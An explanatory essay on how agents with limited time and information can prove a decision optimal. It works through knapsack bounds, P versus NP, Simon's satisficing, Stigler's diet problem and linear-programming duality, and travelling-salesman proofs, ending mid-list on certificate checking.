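# Whether bounded agents can verify that a decision is optimal

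## What it takes to know that a choice is the best one

A choice is optimal if it is at least as good as every other available option, by a stated measure and within a stated model of the situation. Knowing that a choice is optimal can take far more work than finding it. This matters to bounded agents, meaning people, organisations and machines that must decide with limited time, computation, memory and information, as all known agents must. Such an agent can find the best option and still be unable to show that no other option is better. Optimization and the theory of computation deal with proofs about large sets of options, while economics, decision theory and ethics deal with what an agent should do when such proofs are out of reach.

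A small packing problem shows most of the difficulty. A bag holds 10 kg. Item A weighs 6 kg and is worth 30, and items B and C weigh 5 kg each and are worth 24 each. Items can't be split, and the aim is to carry the most value. Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem, and experimenters have given versions of it to untrained people.

A natural rule is to start with the item that gives the most value per kilogram, but this can miss the best choice. A gives 5 per kilogram, while B and C each give 4.8, so A goes in first. That leaves 4 kg of capacity, which is too little for either of the others, and the bag is worth 30. B and C together fill the bag exactly and are worth 48, so following the rule loses more than a third of the value.

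### Proving that nothing is worth more

The claim that B and C are the best packing has three parts: B and C fit, they are worth 48, and nothing else that fits is worth more. We can check the first two by adding up the weights and values of B and C, without considering item A. The third is about every possible packing, so examining B and C alone cannot establish it.

With three items, one can list all eight packings, counting the empty bag. Three are too heavy, because A leaves no room for anything else, and the best of the remaining five is worth 48. But each new item doubles the number of packings, so fifty items allow more than a million billion. For a hundred items, a computer that checked a billion packings a second would need about 40 trillion years.

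The claim can be proved without a list. If the packer could take any fraction of each item, the best plan would be to start with the material worth the most per kilogram. That means taking all of A, for 30, and then 4 kg of B or C, for 19.2, which gives a total of 49.2. No other selection is worth more, since any kilogram left outside the bag is worth no more than any kilogram inside it. Packings that use only whole items are also allowed under this rule, so none of them can be worth more than 49.2. The item values, 30, 24 and 24, are all multiples of 6, so the total for any packing of whole items is too. The next multiple of 6 after 48 is 54, which is above the limit, so 48 is the highest possible total.

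The cut-up version of the problem is a *relaxation*, an easier version with some rules dropped. Dropping a rule can only add options, so the best value in the relaxed problem is at least as high as the best value in the original. This makes it a *bound*, a proven value that no option in the original can beat. The value-per-kilogram rule, which failed on whole items, solves the relaxed problem exactly. Here the bound is 49.2, which drops to 48 because the total value must be a multiple of 6. When the goal is to minimize a cost, the bound is a cost that no plan can go below.

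The *optimality gap* is the difference between the value of the best option found and the best proven bound. A packer who has only thought of A has a gap of 19.2, of which 18 is lost value and 1.2 is slack in the bound, but the packer cannot yet tell how the gap divides between the two. Switching to B and C cuts the gap to 1.2, and the remark about multiples of 6 then tightens the bound and closes the gap without changing what is in the bag. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* argues that software for routing deliveries should report any such bound or gap along with its plan, so that a dispatcher knows whether the plan is the best one or only the best so far. That seems right, and it would also help a dispatcher who has no time to wait for the gap to close.

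A *certificate* is extra information that lets someone check a claim without repeating the search that produced it. The list "B and C" is a certificate that some packing reaches 48, and the argument about cutting items up is a certificate that no packing goes higher.

The proof depended partly on luck. If item C were worth 25 instead of 24, the relaxation would give a bound of 50, while B and C would be worth 49. Knowing that all totals are whole numbers would not close this gap, because 50 is itself a whole number. The packer could still finish the proof by splitting the problem into two cases. If A is in the bag, nothing else fits, so the total is 30. If A is left out, the total is at most 49, the value of B and C together. On a large problem, each case may need splitting again, and the number of cases can grow almost as fast as the list that the packer was trying to avoid.

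### Easy to check, hard to rule out

Complexity theorists study how much work computational problems require, and they treat *polynomial time* as a rough stand-in for "efficient". An algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, such as its square or cube. Doubling the input of a cubic algorithm multiplies the work by eight. Listing every possible packing does not take polynomial time, because each added item doubles the work.

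The standard complexity classes contain yes-or-no problems, so the packing problem has to be restated as a question such as "does some packing reach 48?" The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have such certificates.

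Naming B and C proves that some packing reaches 48. No packing reaches 49, but naming a packing cannot prove that. A claim of optimality always has these two parts, that some choice reaches a value and that none exceeds it. Packing questions belong to NP, so the first part is quick to check once a packing is named. Nobody knows whether the second part, a "no" answer, always has a short certificate. The packing question is among the hardest in NP, in the sense that an efficient method for it would give one for every other NP problem. If its "no" answers always had short certificates, so would the "no" answers of every problem in NP, and NP and coNP would be the same class. Most theorists doubt that they are the same, but no one has proved that they differ.

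The better-known open question is whether P equals NP, or whether every problem whose "yes" answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. If it is, optimality is also quick to prove, since a fast solver returns "no" as reliably as "yes". The question was still open in December 2026. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. His example is a request to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups, and either this problem and tens of thousands of others all have efficient algorithms or none of them do. Proving that P and NP differ requires showing that every possible efficient algorithm fails. As with the bag, this means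 ruling out every alternative, but here there are infinitely many.

Experts disagree about how long the P versus NP question will stay open. Fortnow does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from a person or a machine. Reacting to a run of proofs by AI systems, the theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Both predictions are hunches, and Fortnow had admitted a month earlier, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next.

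Two of those AI results are close enough to the question to cause confusion. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* summarizes as the idea that some problems can be solved only by searching through nearly every possible answer. Older textbooks that say hard problems probably require exponential time are therefore out of date. But the result does not put these problems in P, because, as Eurasia Review points out, a running time can grow more slowly than an exponential and still outgrow every polynomial. Fortnow expects the new method never to beat existing solvers in practice. In November the same two companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that concerns which formulas a computation can evaluate using only additions and multiplications. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026)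 explains that this does not settle the original question, because computations restricted in that way could be much weaker than ordinary ones, so an ordinary program might still manage a task that they cannot.

The classes describe how hard the worst cases become as problems grow, not how hard a particular bag is to pack. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or P and NP could differ while existing solvers handle the problems people care about. If the weights in the packing problem are small whole numbers, one can go through the items in turn and keep a table of the best value for each load from 0 to 10 kg. For a hundred items, that takes about a thousand entries, whereas going through the list of possible packings would take 40 trillion years. But the table grows with the capacity, so it is useless when the capacity is fifty digits long.

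### Best given what?

The proof that 48 is the maximum assumed that the labels were correct. Suppose C's label is wrong and it weighs 5.2 kg. B and C together are then too heavy for the bag, and the best choice is A alone, with a value of 30. That choice is *objectively best*, meaning best given all the facts, whether or not the agent can know them. A packer who had only the labels and took B and C still made the choice that was *best on the evidence*, meaning best given what the agent knew or could reasonably find out. The packer has less of an excuse if there was a scale on the table, because it would have been reasonable to weigh the items.

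An agent may also be unable to work out a fact even when no information is hidden. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) gives the example of chess. The player can see the board and knows the rules, and every position is won, lost or drawn "in an objective sense". But whether the player can tell that a position is won, or only that it is "won or drawn", depends on how far they have worked out the consequences.

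This makes "best on the evidence" harder to define than it looks. The labels on the three items already imply that 48 is the maximum, so in one sense anyone who has read them has all the evidence. Standard decision theory takes this view, treating agents as if they knew every logical consequence of what they know. The statistician Leonard Savage described a problem with this in 1967, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. To comply fully with the theory, a person who has to bet on some remote digit of π would have to calculate it, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox, but could not show it.

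The best choice in a model can differ from the best choice in the world. The packing problem includes only weights and values. If B and C are too bulky to go in together, or if they are two copies of the same guidebook and the second adds very little value, packing both would be a poor choice even though it is the proven optimum of the model. Correcting the labels would not help, because the model does not represent bulk or duplication.

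In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) gave an example from his own work on factory planning. A company facing uncertain orders can keep production and employment steady by paying to hold stock. Finding the best balance between steadiness and the cost of stock is in general a formidable calculation. Simon and his colleagues simplified it by assuming that all the costs were quadratic, meaning that they rise with the square of a quantity. The best rule is then a simple linear formula, and the planner needs to estimate only the expected level of sales, not how widely sales might vary. The formula is optimal for a company with quadratic costs, but Simon called it satisfactory "at best" for a real company, whose costs are only roughly quadratic.

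### Simon's alternative to the optimum

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the perfectly rational agent of economic theory as one that knows all its options, foresees all their consequences and can solve whatever optimization problem identifies the best one. In 1955, Simon said he aimed "to replace the global rationality of economic man" with a kind of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity that organisms, including people, actually have. He called rationality under these limits *bounded rationality*.

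Simon's best-known proposal is *satisficing*. The agent sets an aspiration level, which is a standard for how good an option has to be, and takes the first option it finds that meets it. In Simon's example, a homeowner decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer of at least that much. Offers often come one at a time, and the owner must answer each before seeing the next, so an owner who would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 may have to accept or refuse $16,000 without knowing whether a higher offer will come.

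Simon derived the optimal acceptance price for each day, which equals what the owner can expect to get by refusing today and choosing well from then on. To compute it, the owner must work backwards from the last possible day of sale, using the probabilities of all future offers, which owners do not have. Simon's owner instead starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in. In Simon's account, aspirations in general rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are not.

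Satisficing also changes what the agent has to prove. A packer who wants at least 45 needs only a packing that reaches 45, such as B and C. Finding that packing is proof enough, so the packer doesn't have to rule out a better one. Simon made the same point about production plans, where nobody has to determine whether a better plan exists once one meets the required payoff. He also experimented with two chess positions in which the next sixteen moves could be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways. Looking for a good move instead of the best one reduced his search to fewer than 100 lines of play.

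The weakness of satisficing is that the standard may be set too low or too high. A packer content with 25 stops at item A and gives up 18 without ever learning of it, while one who insists on 50 searches in vain until the standard drops. Simon wanted the minimum set "reasonably" and offered two ways to do this, which the house sale illustrates. An owner who knows the probabilities of future offers can calculate the minimum exactly, and one who does not can adjust it gradually with experience. One could also set the standard by weighing the expected gain from more search against the resources it would use, but Simon replied that the agent generally does not know these quantities either. A related argument is that the effort of looking for the optimum can itself make the result less than optimal. In his lecture, Simon said that a decision maker can look for the optimum of a simplified world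 or for a satisfactory choice in a more realistic one, and that neither approach is better in general.

Any claim that a choice is the best one therefore raises four questions. First, is it the best among which options, by what measure, and given all the facts or only the known ones? Second, what would show that it is the best? This could be a comparison of every option, a bound showing that no option can do better, or weaker evidence that only makes a mistake unlikely. Third, how much work does the check take, and can the person relying on the choice do it, or must they trust someone who did? Fourth, what does the check leave out? The proof about the bag, for example, took every weight from a label and ignored the bag's shape.

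## The cheapest adequate diet: an optimum that can be checked by hand

In *The Cost of Subsistence* (1945), the economist George Stigler looked for the cheapest diet that would meet a man's nutritional needs for a year. He used the 1939 prices of 77 foods and set daily minimums for nine nutrients, including energy. The minimums were the allowances the National Research Council recommended in 1943 for a moderately active 154-pound man, such as 3,000 calories, 70 grams of protein and 0.8 grams of calcium. Debian's *stigler.mod*, an example file that comes with a free optimization program, contains the price and nutrient figures, so anyone can rework the problem.

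Stigler could not list every option, unlike someone choosing which of three items to put in a bag. A shopper can buy any amount of flour, down to a fraction of an ounce, so even two foods allow infinitely many diets.

Stigler started by ruling foods out. A dollar's worth of wheat flour contained at least as much of each of the nine nutrients as a dollar's worth of macaroni, so anyone eating macaroni could switch to flour and lose nothing. Garille and Gass (2001) describe how comparisons like this took Stigler from 77 foods to 15. He then cut the list to nine by explaining that a combination of foods may beat a single food in all respects, according to a passage of his article that Blithe Morning copied out for an internet forum in *Stigler Diet*. Onions were ruled out this way. Navy beans have no vitamin C and spinach has hardly any calories, but a dollar split evenly between the two bought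 more of all nine nutrients than a dollar spent on onions.

Each of these steps is a small proof, but together they show only which foods the cheapest diet does not need. Stigler still had to decide how much to buy of each remaining food. Google's *The Stigler Diet Problem* quotes his complaint that there did not appear to be "any direct method" of minimizing a linear function under linear conditions. So he tried combinations and settled on flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans, at $39.93 a year. He had no proven lower bound to compare this with. According to George Dantzig's *The Diet Problem* (1990), he did not claim it was the minimum, though he gave good reasons to think the cost could not fall much further.

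Dantzig, a mathematician, found a direct method in 1947 while trying to mechanize planning for the US Air Force. It applies to any *linear program*, a problem in which the quantity to minimize or maximize and all the rules are linear. For food, this means twice as much flour costs twice as much and contains twice as much of each nutrient, and the nutrients in different foods add up. The adequate diets form a region with flat sides and corners, and at least one of the cheapest diets lies at a corner. Dantzig's *simplex method* starts at one corner and moves along the edges to cheaper corners until no edge leads to a lower cost.

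Jack Laderman, of the Mathematical Tables Project at the National Bureau of Standards, tested the method on Stigler's data that autumn. He gave nine clerks eight or nine foods each. They worked with hand-operated desk calculators and took about 120 person-days to reach an optimum of $39.69. Stigler's diet cost 24 cents more, or 0.6%. INFORMS's *UPDATED STUDY SHOWS BASELINE ANNUAL DIET COSTS LESS FOR WOMEN THAN MEN* (2000) reports that an IBM 701 computer took 12 minutes to do the calculation in 1953 and that a machine in 2000 took less than a second.

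The course notes *Linear programming duality* give a modern solver's answer, from which we can see what accounts for the 24-cent difference. The weights here follow from the 1939 prices.

| Food | Stigler's diet, per year | Cheapest diet, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat flour | 370 lb, $13.33 | 299 lb, $10.77 |
| Dried navy beans | 285 lb, $16.80 | 378 lb, $22.28 |
| Cabbage | 111 lb, $4.11 | 111 lb, $4.09 |
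| Spinach | 23 lb, $1.85 | 23 lb, $1.83 |
| Evaporated milk | 57 cans, $3.84 | none |
| Beef liver | none | 2.6 lb, $0.69 |
| Total | $39.93 | $39.66 |

The total is $39.66 instead of $39.69 because the notes use a 365-day year. At 365.25 days, the same daily cost of 10.866 cents comes to $39.69.

### Prices that prove a minimum

Anyone can check that the second diet is cheaper than Stigler's by adding up a column. Showing that no diet is cheaper than the second requires another idea, which a problem with two foods is enough to explain.

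Suppose a portion of the first food costs $2 and contains 2 units of iron and 1 unit of calcium, while a portion of the second costs $3 and contains 1 unit of iron and 2 of calcium. A person needs at least 8 units of iron and 10 of calcium. If x and y are the numbers of portions, neither of them negative, the problem is to minimize the cost 2x + 3y under two rules:

- iron: 2x + y ≥ 8
- calcium: x + 2y ≥ 10

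The plan x = 2, y = 4 supplies 2·2 + 4 = 8 units of iron and 2 + 2·4 = 10 units of calcium, so it is adequate. It costs 2·2 + 3·4 = $16.

To show that nothing costs less, put a price of 1/3 of a dollar on each unit of iron and 4/3 on each unit of calcium, and multiply each rule by its price:

- iron rule times 1/3: (2/3)x + (1/3)y ≥ 8/3
- calcium rule times 4/3: (4/3)x + (8/3)y ≥ 40/3

Adding the two lines gives (6/3)x + (9/3)y ≥ 48/3, which is 2x + 3y ≥ 16. The left side is the cost of the diet. Every adequate diet satisfies both rules and therefore costs at least $16, so the plan that costs $16 is optimal.

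A reader can follow those three lines without knowing the simplex method or where the prices came from. Badly chosen prices cannot lead to a false conclusion either, provided that none is negative and no food's nutrients are worth more than the food costs. For example, if iron is priced at 0 and calcium at 3/2, a portion of the first food contains $1.50 worth of nutrients and a portion of the second $3 worth, both within the limits. The required nutrients are then worth 10 · 3/2 = $15, which proves that no diet costs less than $15. This bound is correct, although it leaves an optimality gap of $1.

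The argument works for any number of foods and nutrients. Let food j cost cⱼ per portion and contain aᵢⱼ units of nutrient i, let bᵢ be the minimum for that nutrient, and let xⱼ be the number of portions in some adequate diet. Choose prices pᵢ that are zero or more and that value no food above its cost. Then:

Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ ≥ Σⱼ (Σᵢ pᵢaᵢⱼ)xⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢ(Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ pᵢbᵢ

The first step holds because each food costs at least as much as its nutrients are worth, and no one can eat a negative amount. The middle step adds up the same terms in a different order. The last step holds because the diet supplies at least the minimum of each nutrient and no nutrient has a negative price. So any adequate diet costs at least as much as the required nutrients are worth, which mathematicians call *weak duality*.

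Finding the prices that give the highest bound is also a linear program, called the *dual* of the first. *More general diet problem*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, presents it as the problem of a druggist who sells vitamin pills in competition with a grocer. The druggist wants to earn as much as possible from the vitamins a customer requires, but cannot charge more for pills that match a food's vitamins than the grocer charges for the food.

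By weak duality, the druggist never earns more than the cheapest diet costs, though the most the druggist can earn could still fall short of that cost. Under *strong duality*, if either problem has an optimal solution, so does the other, and the two values are equal. University of Washington's *What's going on?* says in its slides that the competition "is always a tie". Dantzig credits John von Neumann with stating the theorem, though not with formally proving it.

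Strong duality makes optimality much easier to check in linear programs than in the packing problem. Every optimal diet has a set of prices that proves it optimal. In terms of complexity theory, the question "does some adequate diet cost less than $16?" has a short certificate for either answer: a diet for "yes" and a list of prices for "no". The bag problem with items cut into fractions was also a linear program, and the gap arose only from the rule about whole items. Delivery routes can have a similar gap, since prices of this kind give a lower bound that may be less than the length of the best route.

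### The same proof for 77 foods

A proof of this kind for Stigler's diet fits in a small table. The prices in the table, applied to the figures in Debian's file, show that no adequate diet costs less than about 10.86 cents a day.

| Nutrient | Daily minimum | Price | Value of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 3,000 calories | 0.876 cents per 1,000 | 2.628 cents |
| Calcium | 0.8 g | 3.17 cents per g | 2.536 cents |
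| Vitamin A | 5,000 IU | 0.04 cents per 1,000 | 0.200 cents |
| Riboflavin | 2.7 mg | 1.635 cents per mg | 4.415 cents |
| Vitamin C | 75 mg | 0.0144 cents per mg | 1.080 cents |
| Total | | | 10.859 cents |

The other four nutrients have a price of zero. To accept the bound, a checker must confirm that a dollar's worth of each food contains no more than a dollar's worth of nutrients. A dollar bought navy beans with 26,900 calories, 11.4 grams of calcium and 24.6 milligrams of riboflavin, and no vitamin A or C. At the prices in the table, these are worth 23.56 + 36.14 + 40.22 = 99.92 cents, so the beans pass. Repeating this for all the foods takes at most 385 multiplications, or a few hours with a desk calculator. Checking that the diet is adequate takes 45 more, one for each of the nine nutrients in each of the five foods.

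The solver's diet costs 10.866 cents a day, which leaves a gap of less than a hundredth of a cent. The gap comes from rounding the prices, and a few more decimal places would close it. The clerks had recorded each step on separate sheets, which Laderman joined into one large sheet that they nicknamed the Table Cloth. It later disappeared, but the prices and the food data are enough to confirm their result.

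The prices also explain Stigler's error. At these prices, a dollar's worth of evaporated milk contains only about 96 cents' worth of nutrients, so his $3.84 of milk bought about $3.67 worth. That 17-cent loss is most of the difference in cost between his diet and the cheapest one. Protein and iron have a price of zero because the cheapest diet contains so many beans that it supplies about twice the required protein and five times the required iron. Requiring slightly more of either would add nothing to the cost.

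### What the proof takes for granted

The proof covers only 77 foods, and Stigler knew that the list was short. In the passage that Blithe Morning copied, he notes that it leaves out nuts, fresh fish, almost all fresh fruit and many cheap vegetables, and says that a fuller list would lower the cost, possibly by a lot. The proof therefore does not rule out an adequate diet for less than $39.69 in 1939.

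The figures were rough as well. Stigler noted that 100 grams of apple may contain anything from 2.0 to 20.8 units of vitamin C, depending on the variety. The nutrient minimums were no more precise. If the National Research Council had asked for 2.8 milligrams of riboflavin instead of 2.7, the table's prices would still be valid, and by those prices the cheapest diet would have cost over 50 cents a year more. That is more than twice what the clerks saved in 120 days of work.

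The model leaves out taste and variety. When Dantzig asked a government home economist for nutritional data, she turned cold as soon as she understood what he wanted. He found the reason in a footnote at the end of Stigler's article, where Stigler mocked officials for recommending low-cost diets that cost twice as much as his. A proof that $39.69 is the minimum doesn't show whether a diet at twice the price is wasteful or meets needs that Stigler left out, such as more variety than beans and cabbage provide. Stigler was not proposing that anyone eat this way, and Garille and Gass quote him as writing that "No one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone."

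### Five hundred gallons of vinegar

Dantzig tried to eat what a linear program recommended. In the early 1950s, when he was working at the RAND Corporation, his doctor told him to lose weight. He decided to use RAND's IBM 701 to plan his meals from more than 500 foods, with a limit of 1,500 calories a day. He was concerned about hunger rather than cost, so he had the program maximize "the feeling of feeling full", which he measured by the weight of the food minus the weight of the water in it.

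Dantzig's wife Anne thought the first menu was a bit strange but edible, until he came to the last item, 500 gallons of vinegar. His data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so by his measure every gallon was extremely filling. He decided that vinegar was not a food and ran the program again. The next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig dissolved four in a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit it out. The nutritional requirements set no maximum for salt. His doctor explained that most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it. Dantzig added a limit of three cubes, which he describes as the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming.

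The third menu called for two pounds of bran a day. With bran limited, the fourth called for two pounds of blackstrap molasses, which has similar nutrients. Anne then took a few ideas from the menus and put him on a diet of her own, and he lost 22 pounds.

Dantzig told this as a funny story in old age, and versions of it vary. The textbook pages *Optimized Diet* mention only several litres of vinegar and say the story's "truth is not entirely out of the question". *Linear programming duality* says that Dantzig almost died of the diet, but in his own account he got no further than the bouillon.

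The mathematics makes such menus likely. A linear program with only lower limits never needs more foods than it has limits, so a diet with minimums for nine nutrients needs at most nine foods, and nothing keeps the amounts moderate. Wallingford and Masters (2025) report that early diet models usually chose a few foods in extreme quantities. In the example in *Optimized Diet*, the cheapest way for a restaurant to add the vitamins and fibre its dishes need is 290 grams of pickled cucumber, 38 grams of cabbage and 9.5 grams of carrot.

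If the computer worked correctly, every one of Dantzig's menus was optimal for its model. Strong duality guarantees that each had a set of prices that proved it, and a careful clerk could have checked the proof for the vinegar diet and found no mistake. The mistakes were in the model: a wrong figure for the water in vinegar, a missing limit on salt, and a measure of fullness that counted dry weight. Arithmetic can show that a diet is the best one in a model, but showing that the model describes a person's needs well enough to act on takes knowledge of food and of that person.

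The distinction came up early, when Dantzig presented his work at a meeting of the Econometric Society in 1948. The statistician Harold Hotelling objected that "the world is nonlinear". According to the National Academy of Sciences (2024), von Neumann answered for Dantzig that anyone could use the model if their application satisfied its axioms, but not otherwise. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but the user still has to find out whether the axioms hold. For diets they hold only roughly, because nutrients affect one another. Stigler's footnotes cite a 1944 paper on the interrelationships of vitamins. *Optimized Diet* concludes that a linear program can never capture the diet problem perfectly, and adds that few people could state exactly what they want from their food anyway.

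Dantzig improved his model by looking at each answer and fixing whatever was obviously absurd, such as 500 gallons of vinegar. This is sensible for a bounded agent because it does not require a complete list of human needs in advance, but it finds only the faults that someone can see. The updated diets that INFORMS described in 2000 look far more reasonable. They cover all six food groups in the US government's scheme, and one, costing $1.47 a day, includes peanut butter, a banana and some carrot. Yet the diets exceeded the upper limit for manganese and supplied too little copper, which no one would have noticed by reading the menu.

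## The shortest walk to 81,998 bars: found in a day, proved months later

In a linear model, every cheapest diet has a set of prices that proves it is the cheapest. Nobody knows of a similarly short proof that exists for every shortest route. The *travelling salesman problem* is to find the shortest round trip, or tour, that visits each place on a list once, given the distance or travel time between every pair. Like packing an item in the bag, using a road is an all-or-nothing choice.

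William Cook, Daniel Espinoza, Marcos Goycoolea and Keld Helsgaun solved this problem for 81,998 bars in South Korea between December 2024 and March 2025. According to the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*, it is the largest problem based on a road map that anyone has solved with a proof. The list of bars came from a Korean National Police Agency database. A free program, the Open Source Routing Machine (OSRM), estimated the 3,361,795,003 walking times between pairs of bars.

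On 10 December 2024 Cook sent the data to Helsgaun, who works at Roskilde University in Denmark and wrote LKH, a leading program for finding short tours. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* describes what followed. Within an hour Helsgaun had a tour of 15,399,990 seconds. The next day he merged 47 LKH tours into one of 15,386,177 seconds, or just over 178 days, and by 14 December he had reached that length in three independent runs. The proof that no tour is shorter came about three months after the work began. The whole computation would have taken a single processor core roughly 44 years.

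The proof also showed that the one-hour tour was 13,813 seconds longer than the optimal 15,386,177. That is an error of about 0.09%, or less than four hours on a walk of almost six months. The next day's tour was already optimal, so the months of proving did not shorten the walk and only allowed the team to claim that it was the shortest. Cook had been confident in December that the tour was very close to the best, partly because Helsgaun's tour of 40,426 Japanese convenience stores had just turned out to be optimal, but three runs of the same program can all miss the same better tour.

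LKH is a form of *local search*. It starts with some tour, swaps a few links for others, keeps the change if the tour gets shorter, and stops when none of the swaps it tries would shorten the tour. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1977), in *On the Complexity of Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, proved that if distances can be any whole numbers and P differs from NP, a local search whose steps each take polynomial time can stop at a tour that is longer than the shortest by any given factor. So LKH can find an optimal tour, but the fact that it stopped doesn't show that the tour is optimal.

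The Korean bars have too many possible tours to check them all, roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. Cook's team complains that newspapers often take this kind of number to mean that nobody can solve even small cases, and cites a Washington Post article that said a laptop would take 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. That estimate is for listing the routes one by one, which the Korean proof did not do.

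### Rules that every tour obeys

The proof starts from a relaxation, as the proof about the bag did. A linear program gives each link between two bars a value from 0 to 1, where 1 means the walker uses the link and 0 means they don't. The value can be a fraction, which Cook compares to sending half a salesman down each branch of a fork. The linear program also allows every real tour, so its lowest total time is a lower bound on the time of any tour.

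How good the bound is depends on the rules in the program. Suppose a building has three bars on each of two floors, with each upstairs bar directly above a downstairs one. Walking between any two bars on the same floor takes 2 minutes. Going to the bar directly above or below takes 10 minutes, and going to either of the other two bars on that floor takes 12.

A walker arrives at each bar once and leaves it once, so the values of the links at each bar must add up to 2. With six bars, the values of all the links add up to 6. Under this rule alone, the shortest solution is a separate loop on each floor, which takes 6 × 2 = 12 minutes but is not a tour, because it doesn't use the stairs between floors.

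A *subtour rule* excludes it. For any group of bars that leaves some bars out, the links between the group and the rest must add up to at least 2, since the walker has to leave the group and come back. Applied to the upper floor, this means the links between the floors must add up to at least 2. The total is then at least 2 × 10 + 4 × 2 = 28 minutes. Visiting all the bars on one floor and then the other takes exactly 28 minutes, so that tour is optimal.

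Now suppose escalators cut the straight trip between floors to 1 minute and the diagonal one to 3. The solution with the lowest total time gives a value of 1 to each of the three vertical links and ½ to each of the six links within a floor. It takes 3 × 1 + 6 × ½ × 2 = 9 minutes and satisfies all the rules so far, but it isn't a tour, because a tour must use each link fully or not at all. The best tour anyone can find takes 10 minutes, which leaves a gap of 1 minute.

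One more rule closes it. A walker who ends up where they started has changed floors an even number of times. So a tour cannot use all three vertical links unless it also uses a diagonal one. If V is the total value of the vertical links and D that of the diagonal links, every tour obeys V − D ≤ 2, whereas the fractional solution has V − D = 3. The total time is

V + 3D + 2(6 − V − D) = 12 − V + D,

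and the new rule keeps this at 10 or more. The 10-minute tour is therefore optimal.

This is the *cutting-plane method*. The program solves the relaxation, finds a rule that every tour satisfies but the current solution violates, adds that rule, and solves again. Each new rule excludes the current solution but no tours, so the bound can only stay the same or rise. The rule about vertical and diagonal links belongs to a known family, the comb inequalities. Cook's team used the program Concorde to find such rules for the Korean bars and spent January and part of February 2025 adding them.

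### Splitting the tours into cases

On large problems, the cutting planes eventually stop improving the bound much, though a gap remains. The program then splits the tours into two cases and finds a bound for each, a method called *branch-and-bound*.

In the building with escalators, the links between floors add up to 3 in the fractional solution, but a tour must use an even number of them. So we can split the tours into those that use at most 2 links and those that use at least 4. With at most 2, V is at most 2, so the total, 12 − V + D, is at least 10. With at least 4, V is at most 3 and D is at least 1, so the total is also at least 10. Every tour falls into one of these cases, so no tour takes less than 10 minutes. This proves the same result without the comb rule.

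The University of Waterloo's *konbini40426 Computation* gives figures for a real step of this kind, from the tour of Japanese stores. The relaxation gave a bound of 35,574,287 seconds, which was 4,147 seconds below Helsgaun's best tour. The links in and out of one group of stores added up to 2.8. Concorde split the problem on that group and added cutting planes to each case. The bound rose to 35,577,076 seconds for tours that cross the group's boundary twice and to 35,576,908 seconds for tours that cross it four or more times. The lower bound of the two holds for every tour, so a single split reduced the gap to 1,526 seconds.

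The program then splits each case again. It can drop a case once the bound shows that no tour in it beats the best one known, so a good tour from LKH reduces the computation the proof needs. A good tour also lets the program discard links that cannot belong to any better tour. For the Korean bars, the team set the starting limit one second above the length of Helsgaun's tour, so the search had to find a tour of that length itself, which served as a check on the run.

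Progress was not steady. Four searches of the Japanese problem ended with gaps of 404, 148, 380 and 106 seconds before a fifth closed the gap. For Korea, the team spent longer on cutting planes and had Concorde compare 16 ways to split a case before choosing one. Each split cost more, but the search needed far fewer of them. University of Waterloo lists the Korean result with the four largest road-map problems solved before it:

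| Stops | Year solved | Cases in the search | Processor-years in total | Time from start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 | 10 months |
| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 | 18 months |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 | 6 months |
| 40,426 Japanese stores | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 | 2 months |
| 81,998 Korean bars | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 | 3 months |

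The number of stops is a poor predictor of how much computation a problem needs. The Korean problem has slightly more than twice as many stops as the Japanese one but took about the same processor time. The team cannot run enough trials to find out whether this was due to its new strategy or to luck with this particular map.

### A proof in a 32-megabyte file

Few people who doubt a result like this can repeat 44 processor-years of work, but for one older problem they don't have to. That problem has 85,900 points and came from a chip application at Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* lists it as the largest travelling salesman problem of any kind solved so far. Concorde solved it in 2005 and 2006, using more than 136 processor-years.

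When Dantzig and two colleagues solved a 49-city problem in 1954, the proof was short enough to print. They told readers that "the proof that it is optimal is given in Fig. 17". Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009), in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*, did the equivalent for the chip problem with a 32.2-megabyte data file and a checking program of 6,646 lines. The file contains the tour, 18,312 rules, the tree of cases, and a list of dual prices for each final case, like the nutrient prices in the diet proof. The checker works through it as follows:

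1. It adds up the length of the tour, which is 142,382,641 units.
2. It confirms that every tour obeys each of the 18,312 rules.
3. It uses the prices to compute a lower bound for the whole problem, 142,381,678.19. With this bound it discards all but 265,259 of the 3.7 billion links, because no better tour could use the others.
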